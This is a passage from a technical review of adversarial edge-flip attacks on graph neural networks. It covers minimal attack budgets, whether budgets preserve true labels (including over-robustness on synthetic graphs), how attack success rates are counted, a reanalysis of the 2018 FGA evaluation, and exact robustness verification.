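2. Keep at most $\Delta$ flips, by subtracting the $(\Delta+1)$th largest value from all of them and setting negative results to zero.
3. Make the remaining flips in full and check the label. If it has changed, lower the budget by at least one flip, and if it hasn't, raise it by at least one.

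With a budget of one and flip values of $(0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1)$, the second step subtracts 0.7 and leaves only the first flip. Xu and colleagues' projection leaves two flips, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, because it limits the sum of the probabilities rather than the number of flips.

Before the first round, the attack tries one step towards each wrong class and starts with the class whose step reduces the margin most, since the model's second most likely class isn't always the easiest to reach. Over the rounds, the target crosses back and forth over the decision boundary while the steps shrink, and the attack settles on a small set of flips that still works.

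Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 random test nodes in each of four graphs and changed every one of their labels in a GCN with fixed weights. They also tried a version that picks flips greedily:

| Dataset | Total flips, greedy | Total flips, MiBTack | MiBTack flips per target | Average degree of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 385 | 330 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Citeseer | 484 | 444 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
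| PubMed | 357 | 348 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| PolBlogs | 2,038 | 1,961 | 7.8 | 27.4 |

A budget equal to the target's degree is therefore about three times what an attacker needs for the average node on Cora, PubMed and PolBlogs. Attacks on PolBlogs take six times as many flips per target as attacks on Cora, but relative to degree the two graphs are about equally easy to attack. Citeseer takes few flips in absolute terms, but about twice as many relative to degree as the other three graphs.

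The averages may be slightly low because a GCN typically misclassifies about a fifth of Cora's test nodes before any attack, and any such nodes among the 250 would need no flips. If 50 of the 250 were already misclassified, the other 200 would have needed an average of about 1.65 flips each.

MiBTack used 14% fewer flips on Cora but only 3% fewer on PubMed. Greedy selection is hard to improve on when one or two flips are enough, because there are few combinations for it to miss.

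These numbers are upper limits on the true minimum because the search can miss a smaller set of flips. On Cora, leaving out the step that chooses the starting class raised the total from 330 to 364 with the same model and targets. An attacker could check low values by testing every smaller set of flips, since a Cora node has only 2,707 possible single flips and 3.7 million pairs.

Robustness tended to rise with degree, but many nodes needed fewer flips than half their degree. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the nodes into ten equal groups by robustness. Nodes that needed more flips were classified correctly more often and with more confidence. The model was overconfident about the nodes easiest to attack and underconfident about the hardest.

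The smallest sufficient budget also depends on the trained model. MiBTack stops as soon as a node has barely crossed the decision boundary, so some targets returned to their correct class after retraining. Requiring the original model to misclassify targets by a larger margin brought accuracy after retraining close to zero, but took more flips. On Cora, a defended model that removes links between nodes with few features in common was still about 70% accurate under the flips that made the GCN misclassify every target. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the search to links that this defence would keep, accuracy fell sharply with only slightly more flips.

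## Whether a budget keeps the true label unchanged

Zhang and colleagues searched for the smallest sufficient budget and changed the GCN's prediction for every target. They counted each change as a mistake by the model, which is right only if the true label stays the same after the graph is altered. A budget is supposed to ensure this by keeping the alterations small.

If someone alters a few pixels in a photograph of a cat, a person can check that it still looks like a cat, so a model that now classifies it as a dog is wrong. Zügner and colleagues argued that this check fails for graphs because nobody can judge a large graph by eye and a link can't change by an invisibly small amount.

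Counting a changed prediction as a successful attack therefore assumes four things:

1. The model's prediction was right before the attack.
2. The model's prediction is different after the attack.
3. An altered graph within the budget is hard to tell apart from the original.
4. A graph that is hard to tell apart from the original deserves the same label.

Researchers can directly compare the model's predictions before and after an attack. It is much harder to test whether the edge flips are noticeable, and whether unnoticeable flips leave the true label unchanged.

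### Nettack's test of the degree distribution

Zügner and colleagues argued that a budget alone might not be enough, so Nettack also has to preserve the graph's degree distribution. In many networks this roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with $d$ links is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. The test takes the list $\mathcal D_G$ of all degrees in graph $G$ that are at least $d_{\min}$ and estimates the exponent:

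$$\alpha_G\approx 1+|\mathcal D_G|\Big[\sum_{d_i\in\mathcal D_G}\ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac12}\Big]^{-1}.$$

It then compares two explanations of the original graph $G$ and the altered graph $G'$. Either one power law produced both lists of degrees, or each list has its own. With $\ell$ as the log-likelihood of a list under its best-fitting power law, Nettack accepts a flip only if

$$\Lambda=2\,\ell(\mathcal D_G)+2\,\ell(\mathcal D_{G'})-2\,\ell(\mathcal D_G\cup\mathcal D_{G'})<0.004 .$$

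(The paper prints the last term of $\ell$ with a plus sign. A distribution that falls as the degree rises needs a minus.)

The threshold is less strict than it looks, because an altered graph keeps nearly all of the original's degrees. Statisticians usually conclude that two samples differ if a gap as large as theirs would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Zügner and colleagues set this figure to 95%, so two independent samples from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time.

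Suppose the test includes 2,000 nodes and the logarithm in the formula averages 1. For small changes, $\Lambda$ is about $1{,}000\,\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the relative change in the sum of logarithms. The target has four links, and the attacker uses all six flips in Nettack's budget to link it to six other nodes with four links each. The sum rises by $\ln(10/4)+6\ln(5/4)\approx2.3$, so $\epsilon\approx0.0011$ and $\Lambda\approx0.0013$. The graph passes the test by a wide margin, even though the target now has six new neighbours and only four old ones.

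An attacker can also rewire a graph without changing any node's degree. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) describes a swap that replaces a link $i$–$j$ between two nodes of one class and a link $u$–$v$ between two nodes of another with the links $i$–$v$ and $u$–$j$. Every node keeps its degree, so $\Lambda$ stays at 0, but two same-class links have become between-class links. Repeating the swap can turn a homophilic graph into a heterophilic one. If the swapped nodes have matching degrees, the swap also preserves degree assortativity (the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree), which Li and colleagues had proposed as a measure of noticeability.

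Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily an attacker can get past such checks. They used Nettack's test and three others, which compare the distributions of degree, clustering (how many of a node's neighbours are linked to each other) and node homophily. On Cora, their attacker used PGD to collect four times as many candidate flips as the budget allowed, then chose those that disturbed the test least. This lowered the four noticeability scores by 64% to 100%. The attack lost at most 2 percentage points of its effect on accuracy, and it got stronger when evading Nettack's test or the clustering test.

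All four tests needed changes to more than 10% of the links before they detected this attacker at the usual 5% significance level, which is far looser than Nettack's own threshold. Jo and colleagues instead propose HidenSeek, a measure that trains a model to pick out added links. It is harder to evade, but it measures whether a defender could find the altered links, and an easily found attack can still leave the true label unchanged.

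### Preserving homophily

Homophily is more closely tied to the labels than node degrees are. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) measures it at each node $u$ by comparing the node's features with those of its neighbours:

$$h_u=\cos\Big(X_u,\ \sum_{j\in\mathcal N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\Big).$$

An attack is homophily-unnoticeable if the distribution of $h_u$ over the graph stays close to the original. For attacks that add new nodes, the paper argues that an attacker can't easily enforce this as a hard limit and recheck it after each change, as Nettack does with degrees. The paper therefore adds a penalty to the attack loss instead.

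The measure is less useful for edge flips. Gosch and colleagues point out that, in the 2022 paper's results, added nodes gave the distribution a long tail of unusual values, but edge flips barely changed it. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) reports a similar result for graphs of how news stories spread online. Even with a 25% budget, no altered test graph had lower homophily than the lowest value in the training set. By contrast, *Disttack* (2024) found that Metattack and SGA clearly shifted the distribution, so the result seems to depend on the attack and the graph.

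Liu, Wang and colleagues limited how much an attack could reduce the share of same-class links. They used the model's predictions in place of the test nodes' labels, so their check depends on the kind of prediction that the attacker is trying to corrupt.

An attacker can also preserve $h_u$ while changing the evidence about a node's class by linking the target to nodes of another class whose features resemble the target's own. The neighbours' average features hardly change, but most of the neighbours now belong to the other class.

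### Graphs with a computable right answer

Gosch and colleagues generated graphs whose correct labels they could compute, so they didn't have to guess which properties protect the label. They used a contextual stochastic block model, which assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability and draws its features from a normal distribution centred on the mean for that class. The model then links each pair of nodes with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't. In a graph of 1,000 nodes this gives about 3.9 links per node, 3.2 of them within the class, which nearly matches Cora.

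$K$ is the distance between the centres of the two clouds, measured in standard deviations, and it sets how informative the features are. At $K=0.1$ the clouds almost coincide, so the features are nearly useless. At $K=5$ the clouds hardly overlap, and the features alone identify the class 99.3% of the time.

Because they know these probabilities, Gosch and colleagues can compute which class is more likely for any node, given its features, its links and the labels of the other nodes. The Bayes-optimal classifier always picks the more likely class, and no classifier can be right more often on average. If a set of edge flips changes the Bayes-optimal classifier's answer, they treat the node's true label as changed.

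### A node with two links that gets four more

A node in such a graph has two links, both to nodes of its own class. Nettack's budget of degree plus two allows four flips, and the attacker uses them to link the node to four nodes of the other class.

A same-class link is $0.63/0.15=4.2$ times as likely as a between-class link, so each link to the old class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by 4.2, and each link to the other class divides them by 4.2. Missing links carry almost no information, because nearly all pairs are unlinked. With two links to the old class, the odds are $4.2^2\approx17.6$ to 1 in its favour. After the attack they are $4.2^{2-4}$, or about 17.6 to 1 against it.

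The node's features can still make the old label the more likely one. If they lie at the centre of the old class's feature distribution, they multiply the odds of the old label by $e^{K^2/2}$, which is 1.6 at $K=1$, 7.4 at $K=2$ and 90 at $K=3$.

| $K$ | Accuracy from features alone | Probability of old class before | Probability of old class after four new links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 97% | 9% |
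| 2 | 83.4% | 99% | 30% |
| 3 | 92.6% | over 99.9% | 84% |

If a model switches to the other class after this attack, its new prediction is correct at $K=1$ and wrong at $K=3$. The attacker would count even the correct switch as a success.

The same result holds for a node with any number of links. Adding $d+2$ between-class links to a node with $d$ links puts the other class ahead by at least two links, whatever the node's original neighbours were. The links then favour the other class by at least 17.6 to 1, and only strong evidence from the features can outweigh them.

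### How many nodes change their true label

Gosch and colleagues sampled ten graphs for each value of $K$ and added 1,000 new nodes to each, one at a time. They linked each new node to nodes of the other class with similar features until they had used up the budget, and checked whether the Bayes-optimal classifier's prediction changed.

| $K$ | One flip | Two flips | Flips equal to degree | Degree plus two |
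|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.3% | 35.9% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 11.2% | 31.2% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 25.7% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 14.1% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 6.2% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 9.0% | 24.8% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

Gosch and colleagues found that a budget of degree plus two allowed edge flips that changed the true label for 99.4% of target nodes at $K=1$, but only 9.1% at $K=5$, where a classifier hardly needs the links. The budget therefore allows the label to change for most nodes where the links matter, which is where graph neural networks are most useful. These shares are lower bounds, because the study tried only one set of flips per node.

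### Over-robustness

When an attack changes a graph's edges, a model can fail by changing its prediction while the true label stays the same, which is an adversarial example in the proper sense. It can also fail by keeping its prediction after the true label has changed, which Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness. For both failures, they require the model to agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier before the attack.

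Over-robustness raises a model's score on ordinary robustness measures. At $K=1$, a model whose predictions stayed the same under every set of three edge flips would score perfectly but give the wrong answer on 47% of the graphs that Gosch and colleagues built with three flips.

To measure over-robustness, they counted how many edge flips a model withstood at each node, divided by the node's degree, then repeated the count but stopped when the true label changed. With a budget equal to the degree and $K=0.5$, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's apparent robustness when the attacker added neighbours with similar features. The share was 11.4% with Nettack and 7.6% with GR-BCD, which uses the victim's own gradients. A strong attack usually fools the model before the true label changes, so less of the measured robustness comes from flips after that change.

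Over-robustness arises partly because a GCN uses the features of a node's neighbours but not their labels. If the attacker links the target to nodes from other classes whose features resemble those of the target's class, the GCN's inputs barely change. Gosch and colleagues therefore added label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links and combines them with the GCN's predictions. This reduced over-robustness at $K=0.5$ from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy.

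Weak attacks can also produce the wrong robustness ranking. Under DICE, for example, pure label propagation looks like the least robust method, but after correcting for changed labels, it is the most robust at $K\le0.5$. With strong attacks, the uncorrected ranking mostly agreed with the corrected one.

### Do the results carry over to real graphs?

Jo and colleagues object that the analysis covers only synthetic graphs, where an optimal classifier is available, and is difficult to extend to real graphs. The synthetic graphs have two classes and Gaussian node features, while Cora has seven classes and word features that aren't Gaussian. The share of changed labels also depends heavily on $K$, which has no given value for a citation network.

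Gosch and colleagues partly addressed this with a second generator, in which new nodes prefer to link to nodes that already have many links, producing a power-law degree distribution. They found similar over-robustness on these graphs. They also ran Nettack on them with and without its degree test and measured almost the same over-robustness.

Their evidence from real graphs is indirect. They trained a GCN on most of Cora-ML's labels, then linked each test node to similar nodes from one other class until its prediction changed. The median node that started with one link kept its prediction after more than ten additions when the new links went to the class that was hardest to push it into. Label propagation alone changed its prediction after fewer than half as many additions, and its test accuracy was 84.0%, compared with the GCN's 87.1%. It seems unlikely that a paper with one link to its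 own field and ten to another still belongs to the first, but no reference classifier exists to check this.

The true label also means something different in a real citation network, where it is the paper's topic. Fake citations can't change that topic, so a model that keeps its correct prediction is still right. Gosch and colleagues' standard fits cases where the new links reflect a real change, such as an attacker taking over a social media account and using it maliciously. If the links are forged, a changed prediction is a real error, but even the best classifier might make it if it relied on the graph being accurate, so the attack reveals a problem with the data more than a flaw in the model.

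Nettack often finds these altered graphs. Gosch and colleagues ran it against a model that ignores links, so that it always used its whole budget. With a budget of the node's degree plus two, its flips changed the true label of 90.1% of nodes at $K=1$ and 79.6% at $K=2$. At $K=0.1$ the share was only 63.9%, because Nettack's surrogate model was poor and the attack sometimes added same-class links.

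But an attack on an ordinary GCN often succeeds long before it uses up that budget. The first one or two flips can change the prediction without changing the true label, which is a real error even if further flips would change that label. Gosch and colleagues accept this and say that the usual budgets contain both true adversarial examples and graphs whose label has changed.

### Reading a high success rate

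In the synthetic graphs at $K=1$, an attacker with a budget of the target's degree plus two could change even the Bayes-optimal classifier's answer for 99.4% of targets, so a success rate near 100% at that budget doesn't show that a model is fragile. With a single edge flip, the attacker could change the optimal classifier's answer for only 9.1% of targets, or 14.3% when the features are almost useless.

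In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark of citation networks, Nettack has a 27.8% success rate with one flip. This is about twice the higher of those figures, which suggests that many of its successes are real errors. Fang and colleagues' figures of 90% and above for FGA and Nettack on Cora are harder to interpret because their budget equalled the target's degree, which on the synthetic graphs is enough to change the true label of 55% of nodes at $K=1$.

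The number of flips needed to change the prediction is more informative than the budget. On Cora, Zhang and colleagues' search needed flips equal to only about a third of the average degree, so in most of its successful attacks the evidence probably still favors the old label. On Citeseer it needed nearly two-thirds, which is less reassuring.

Attacks with one budget for the whole graph are the least reliable at keeping true labels unchanged, because they can concentrate flips on a few nodes. Gosch and colleagues, in their later paper on adversarial training, cite the synthetic results as a further reason for LR-BCD's local limits. The usual local limit is half the node's degree. Under that limit, the old class in the synthetic model keeps a majority of the node's links if it started with more than three-quarters of them. The average share in Cora is 81%, so the limit protects a typical node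 but not one whose neighbours were already mixed. For example, if a node has three same-class links and one other, two flips can produce a tie, and the node's class then depends on its features.

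## How attack success is counted

Even when an attack leaves every true label unchanged, its reported success depends on how researchers treat targets that the model misclassified before the attack and how many edge flips they record for a failed attack.

### Four measures

Suppose an attacker goes after $n$ targets, and the victim classified $n_0$ of them correctly beforehand. Afterwards it misclassifies $n_{\text{new}}$ of those $n_0$, and $n_{\text{wrong}}$ of all $n$ targets. $L_v$ is the number of flips recorded for target $v$. The usual measures are

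$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{n_{\text{new}}}{n_0},\qquad \text{misclassification rate}=\frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n},$$

$$\text{adversarial accuracy}=1-\frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n},\qquad \text{average modified links}=\frac1n\sum_v L_v .$$

The denominator of the success rate varies between papers. In their survey, Sun and colleagues define the rate as successful attacks divided by all attacks, while Fang and colleagues divide by all target nodes. As worded, both definitions use $n$ instead of $n_0$ as the denominator if some targets were already misclassified.

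For example, an attacker picks 100 targets, of which the victim model classifies 80 correctly. The attack makes the model misclassify 40 of those 80, and the 20 it already got wrong stay wrong.

| What the researcher reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New errors among targets that were right before | 40 ÷ 80 | 50% |
| New errors among all targets | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| All errors among all targets | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
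| Adversarial accuracy | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |

Suppose a model misclassifies 20% of the target nodes before an attack, and the attack makes it misclassify another 40%. The attack's success rate is 40% if it counts newly misclassified nodes as a share of all targets, 50% if it counts them as a share of the targets the model initially got right, and 60% if it counts every target misclassified after the attack. An attack that did nothing would score 0% on the first two measures and 20% on the third. This difference is larger for weaker models. A GCN misclassifies about 29% of Citeseer's test nodes before any attack, and Gosch and colleagues' GCN misclassified 58% on Squirrel.

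One remedy is to attack only correctly classified nodes, as Ngo and colleagues do, although their printed pseudocode counts correct predictions and so would compute adversarial accuracy rather than attack success. Another is to report accuracy both before and after the attack, as Geisler and colleagues do in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*.

### Counting the links of a failed attack

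The average number of modified links is meant to measure how few link changes an attack needs. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) describes it as the average perturbation size that leads to a successful attack, but its formula divides by the number of all attacks. The description and the formula differ whenever an attack fails, because nobody knows how many links a failed attack would have needed.

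In the 2018 evaluation of FGA, Chen and colleagues stopped at 20 links and recorded 20 for every failure. Suppose attack A fools 8 of 10 targets with three links each and fails on the other two, while attack B fools all 10 with seven links each:

| How failures count | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| As 20 links | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| As 50 links | 12.4 | 7.0 |

With a cap of 20 links, attack A appears to need slightly fewer links on average than attack B, but with a cap of 50 it appears to need many more. Leaving out the failures is also misleading, because an attack that succeeds only on the easiest targets then appears to need the fewest links. The average with a cap of 20 understates how many links attack A would need for all ten targets, because its two failures need more than 20 links or can't succeed at all.

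The capped average does have a sound interpretation. If $\text{ASR}(k)$ is the success rate with at most $k$ links, then

$$\frac1n\sum_v \min(L_v,20)=\sum_{k=0}^{19}\big(1-\text{ASR}(k)\big).$$

For attack A, the failure rate is 100% at budgets of 0, 1 and 2 links and 20% at the 17 budgets from 3 to 19, and these rates sum to $3+3.4=6.4$. The capped average therefore summarizes the whole success curve up to the cap, not the number of links that a typical successful attack uses.

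### The 2018 evaluation of FGA

Chen and colleagues tested FGA on Cora, Citeseer and a version of PolBlogs with 1,490 blogs and 19,090 links. In each network they drew 20 random targets from every class, or 140 in Cora, 120 in Citeseer and 40 in PolBlogs. They used 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and the rest for testing.

For each target, they altered up to 20 links and then retrained the GCN. They also ran GraRep, DeepWalk, node2vec, LINE and GraphGAN on the altered graphs and classified the resulting vectors with logistic regression.

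The FGA paper compares FGA with Nettack, DICE and random flips. Nettack and DICE changed only the target's own links, so direct FGA is the fair comparison for them. The random flips could fall anywhere in the network. The table lists the success rate against the GCN first, then the capped average number of changed links.

| Network | Direct FGA | Nettack | DICE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100%, 3.21 | 92.87%, 6.09 | 54.95%, 9.13 | 6.31%, 16.99 |
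| Citeseer | 100%, 3.88 | 87.50%, 6.88 | 70.37%, 9.87 | 2.47%, 19.36 |
| PolBlogs | 85.74%, 8.82 | 82.97%, 11.89 | 50.27%, 11.85 | 0%, 20.00 |

Direct FGA has the highest success rate and the lowest average number of modified links on all three networks. How well these figures measure the attacks depends on which targets were counted. Chen and colleagues write that they divide by all target nodes, but they seem to have left out the targets that the GCN already misclassified. Otherwise, random flips on Citeseer would have counted as successful on roughly 30% of targets, not 2.47%.

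The decimals in the reported success rates support the reading that only targets the GCN classified correctly are counted. On Citeseer, the rates for random flips and DICE are exactly 2 and 57 out of 81, and the 91.36% reported for indirect FGA is 74 out of 81. The GCN would then have classified 81 of the 120 targets correctly, or 67.5%, which is about what one would expect on Citeseer. On Cora, the rates for random flips and DICE are 7 and 61 out of 111, and 111 is 79% of the 140 targets.

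Nettack's success rates don't correspond to whole numbers of targets, since 87.50% of 81 is 70.9 and 92.87% of 111 is 103.1. Nettack may therefore have been tested on a somewhat different set of targets. On PolBlogs, no whole number of successes out of 40 or fewer targets gives 85.74%, so that figure is presumably an average over several runs, though the paper doesn't describe them. Each of the 40 targets accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so FGA's 2.8-point lead over Nettack there is about one blog.

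The gap in the average number of links is more convincing. On PolBlogs, FGA failed on 14.26% of targets. Each failure counts as 20 links, so failures add $0.1426\times20=2.85$ to its average of 8.82. The remaining 5.97, spread over the 85.74% of attacks that succeeded, is about 7 links per successful attack. The same calculation gives 10.2 links for Nettack and only 3.8 for DICE, which appears to need the fewest links because it fooled only half of the targets, presumably the easiest half.

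These adjusted figures are rough because the reported averages and success rates don't always fit the stated rule. Random flips failed on 93.69% of Cora targets, so recording 20 links for each failure should give an average of at least 18.7, but the paper reports 16.99. The averages and success rates may come from different targets or runs.

### Twenty links on a sparse and a dense network

The average degree is 4.0 in Cora, 2.9 in Citeseer and 25.6 in this version of PolBlogs, so a budget of 20 links is five times the average degree in Cora, seven times in Citeseer and about 0.8 times in PolBlogs. With that budget, an attacker could delete all four links of a typical Cora paper and still add 16 to papers on another subject, but couldn't delete every link of a blog that has 25. The success rates of 100% and 85.74% therefore measure two different tasks, and most of the difference between them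 may come from the budget.

A limit of 20 links also makes it hard to tell attacks apart on the sparse networks. On Citeseer, DICE fooled the classifier built on LINE for 96.72% of targets, compared with 100% for direct FGA, even though DICE chooses its links at random once it knows the classes. Another problem is that a budget of the target's degree plus two was often enough to change the true label in Gosch and colleagues' synthetic graphs. The average of 3.21 links on Cora is better evidence than the 100% success rate because it is below the average degree.

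If we divide the average number of links FGA changed by the network's average degree, PolBlogs goes from the hardest of the three networks to attack to the easiest. The ratio is 0.34 on PolBlogs, 0.80 on Cora and 1.36 on Citeseer. But a few very well-connected blogs raise the average degree of PolBlogs, so a randomly drawn blog may well have had fewer than 25 links. Chen and colleagues don't report the degrees of their targets.

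They also attacked two groups of 40 important nodes in each network. Hubs have the most links, and bridge nodes lie on the most shortest paths between other nodes. Each cell again gives the success rate against the GCN and the capped average.

| Network | Hubs, direct FGA | Hubs, Nettack | Bridges, direct FGA | Bridges, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.18%, 6.62 | 85.71%, 8.64 | 88.89%, 4.78 | 86.21%, 7.07 |
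| Citeseer | 100%, 5.23 | 97.22%, 7.89 | 96.97%, 5.03 | 82.59%, 7.63 |
| PolBlogs | 45.00%, 15.28 | 10.00%, 18.95 | 54.05%, 14.95 | 45.95%, 13.08 |

An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on how researchers choose the targets. On PolBlogs, targeting hubs instead of random blogs cuts FGA's success rate from 85.74% to 45% and Nettack's from 82.97% to 10%, because the same budget of 20 flips is a small part of a hub's neighbourhood. On Cora, where hubs have far fewer links, FGA still succeeds on 87% of them.

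FGA fooled more of the bridge nodes on PolBlogs than Nettack did, but Nettack has the lower average number of changed links, so the two measures favor different attacks. Excluding the capped failures, FGA changed about 10.7 links per success and Nettack about 4.9.

Direct FGA also transferred to the five other methods, fooling them on at least 96% of targets on Cora and Citeseer and on 80% to 82% on PolBlogs. Its success rate was higher than Nettack's in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and network, all except LINE on Cora (96.04% against 96.34%). However, transfer required more links. On Cora, FGA needed between 5.57 and 6.40 links on average against these methods, compared with 3.21 against the GCN.

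In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) designed a test that avoids much of this dependence on degree. For each split of the data, they drew 20 targets from each of six degree groups (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 to 10, and 15 to 25) and raised the budget up to twice the target's degree. They kept the strongest attack at every budget and summarised the resulting curve by the area under it. This area works like the capped average of modified links, except that the budget is measured relative to degree.

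For attacks on a whole test set, one study measured the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, counting only the part above the accuracy of a model that ignores links. Once an attack pushes a graph neural network below that accuracy, its owner would do better to use the model that ignores links.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Anyone can verify a successful attack by applying the flips and checking that the prediction changes, but a failed attack shows only that one search, with one loss and one budget, found no flips that work. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of targets whose predictions some set of flips within the budget would change, and the measured adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack.

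Testing a defence with attacks built on an undefended GCN and then transferred can greatly overstate its robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences for graph neural networks and, before running any experiments, chose seven to attack with full knowledge of how each one works. These adaptive attacks lowered the area-based robustness score by 40% on average compared with transferred attacks. Almost half of the seven defences were less robust than an ordinary GCN.

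The worst case was SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its strongest patterns. It had looked robust because earlier attackers used their flips on links that this step removes, including most of the links that Nettack adds. The gradients through the step are also too unstable to be much use, so Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced it, only when computing gradients, with a weight on each possible link that measures how well the link fits the strong patterns and so how likely it is to survive. With a budget of 2% of the links on Cora ML, SVD-GCN's accuracy fell below 24%.

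### Exact verification

Proving that a node is safe requires ruling out every set of flips within the budget. There are usually too many sets to test one at a time, so verifiers rule out many at once. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) do this in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* with upper and lower bounds on every number the network computes.

Suppose a target node adds up the values 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 from its five neighbours, and the attacker may delete up to two links. At least three neighbours remain, so the sum can't fall below $3+2+1=6$. If the prediction changes only when the sum is below 6, the node is safe, and the verifier has shown this for all 16 possible graphs with one calculation.

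With several layers the bounds become loose, because the verifier computes the worst case for each number separately, even though there may be no single set of flips that produces all of them. If the bounds don't show whether the prediction can change, the verifier picks one link and computes tighter bounds for the case where it is deleted and the case where it is kept. It stops when it has ruled out every case or found a graph on which the prediction changes. In the worst case, the number of graphs to consider doubles with every link that the attacker may change.

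Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, instead write the whole network as a list of equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each possible flip. A general-purpose solver then looks for values that make another class score at least as high as the predicted one. If none exist, the node is safe. Their tool, GNNev, starts with the last layer and adds earlier layers only if the simpler problem has a solution.

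For each of Cora's 2,708 nodes, Lu and colleagues computed the smallest number of edge deletions that changes the node's prediction. Their network had four layers that summed neighbours' vectors, and it kept the direction of citations, so a node received information only along its incoming links.

| Deletions allowed | Nodes whose prediction can change | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 21.4% |
| 2 | 929 | 34.3% |
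| 3 | 1,101 | 40.7% |
| Any number | 1,244 | 45.9% |

The verifier failed to settle another 17 nodes within ten minutes each, so the true share of nodes vulnerable to one deletion lies between 21.4% and 22.0%. No attack restricted to one deletion can exceed 22.0% on this network. An attack that reached only 15% would miss almost a third of the vulnerable nodes, which its success rate alone wouldn't show.

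These shares count changed predictions, whether or not the original prediction was right. A node that the model misclassified at first but classifies correctly after a deletion counts as vulnerable here, though it wouldn't count as a successful attack under any of the four measures above. The shares also depend on which rival classes are checked, because some verifiers check only whether one particular class can overtake the predicted one. Lu and colleagues could verify 84% of cases on Cora against a single rival class and 63% against all rival classes, over budgets of one, two, five and ten deletions.

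The guarantees also cover only the flips included in the verification. The Cora results are for deletions, and a paper with no incoming links is automatically safe from those. Gradient attackers mostly add links. When Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska tested additions on Cora and Citeseer, they allowed only one randomly chosen missing link into each node, out of thousands. Even with this restriction, GNNev could not decide 152 Citeseer nodes within five minutes each when the budget was ten and the network took the maximum over neighbours.

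Molecules are small enough to allow an exact success rate at low budgets. For a three-layer network on MUTAG, GNNev proved that only 6 of the 188 molecules keep their predicted label whichever single edge is deleted, so the exact success rate for one deletion is 97%. With five deletions allowed, GNNev determined whether the label could change for 148 of the 188 molecules within its time limit.

Both verifiers hold the model's weights fixed, whereas Chen and colleagues retrained the GCN after each attack. A guarantee against poisoning has to cover every model that training on an altered graph could produce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) builds on a method from image classification that splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and takes a majority vote. If each altered training example can affect only one model,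 an attacker who alters three examples can change at most three votes, so a class that leads by more than six votes can't lose. That guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single GCN trained on the whole graph, which is what FGA attacked in 2018.
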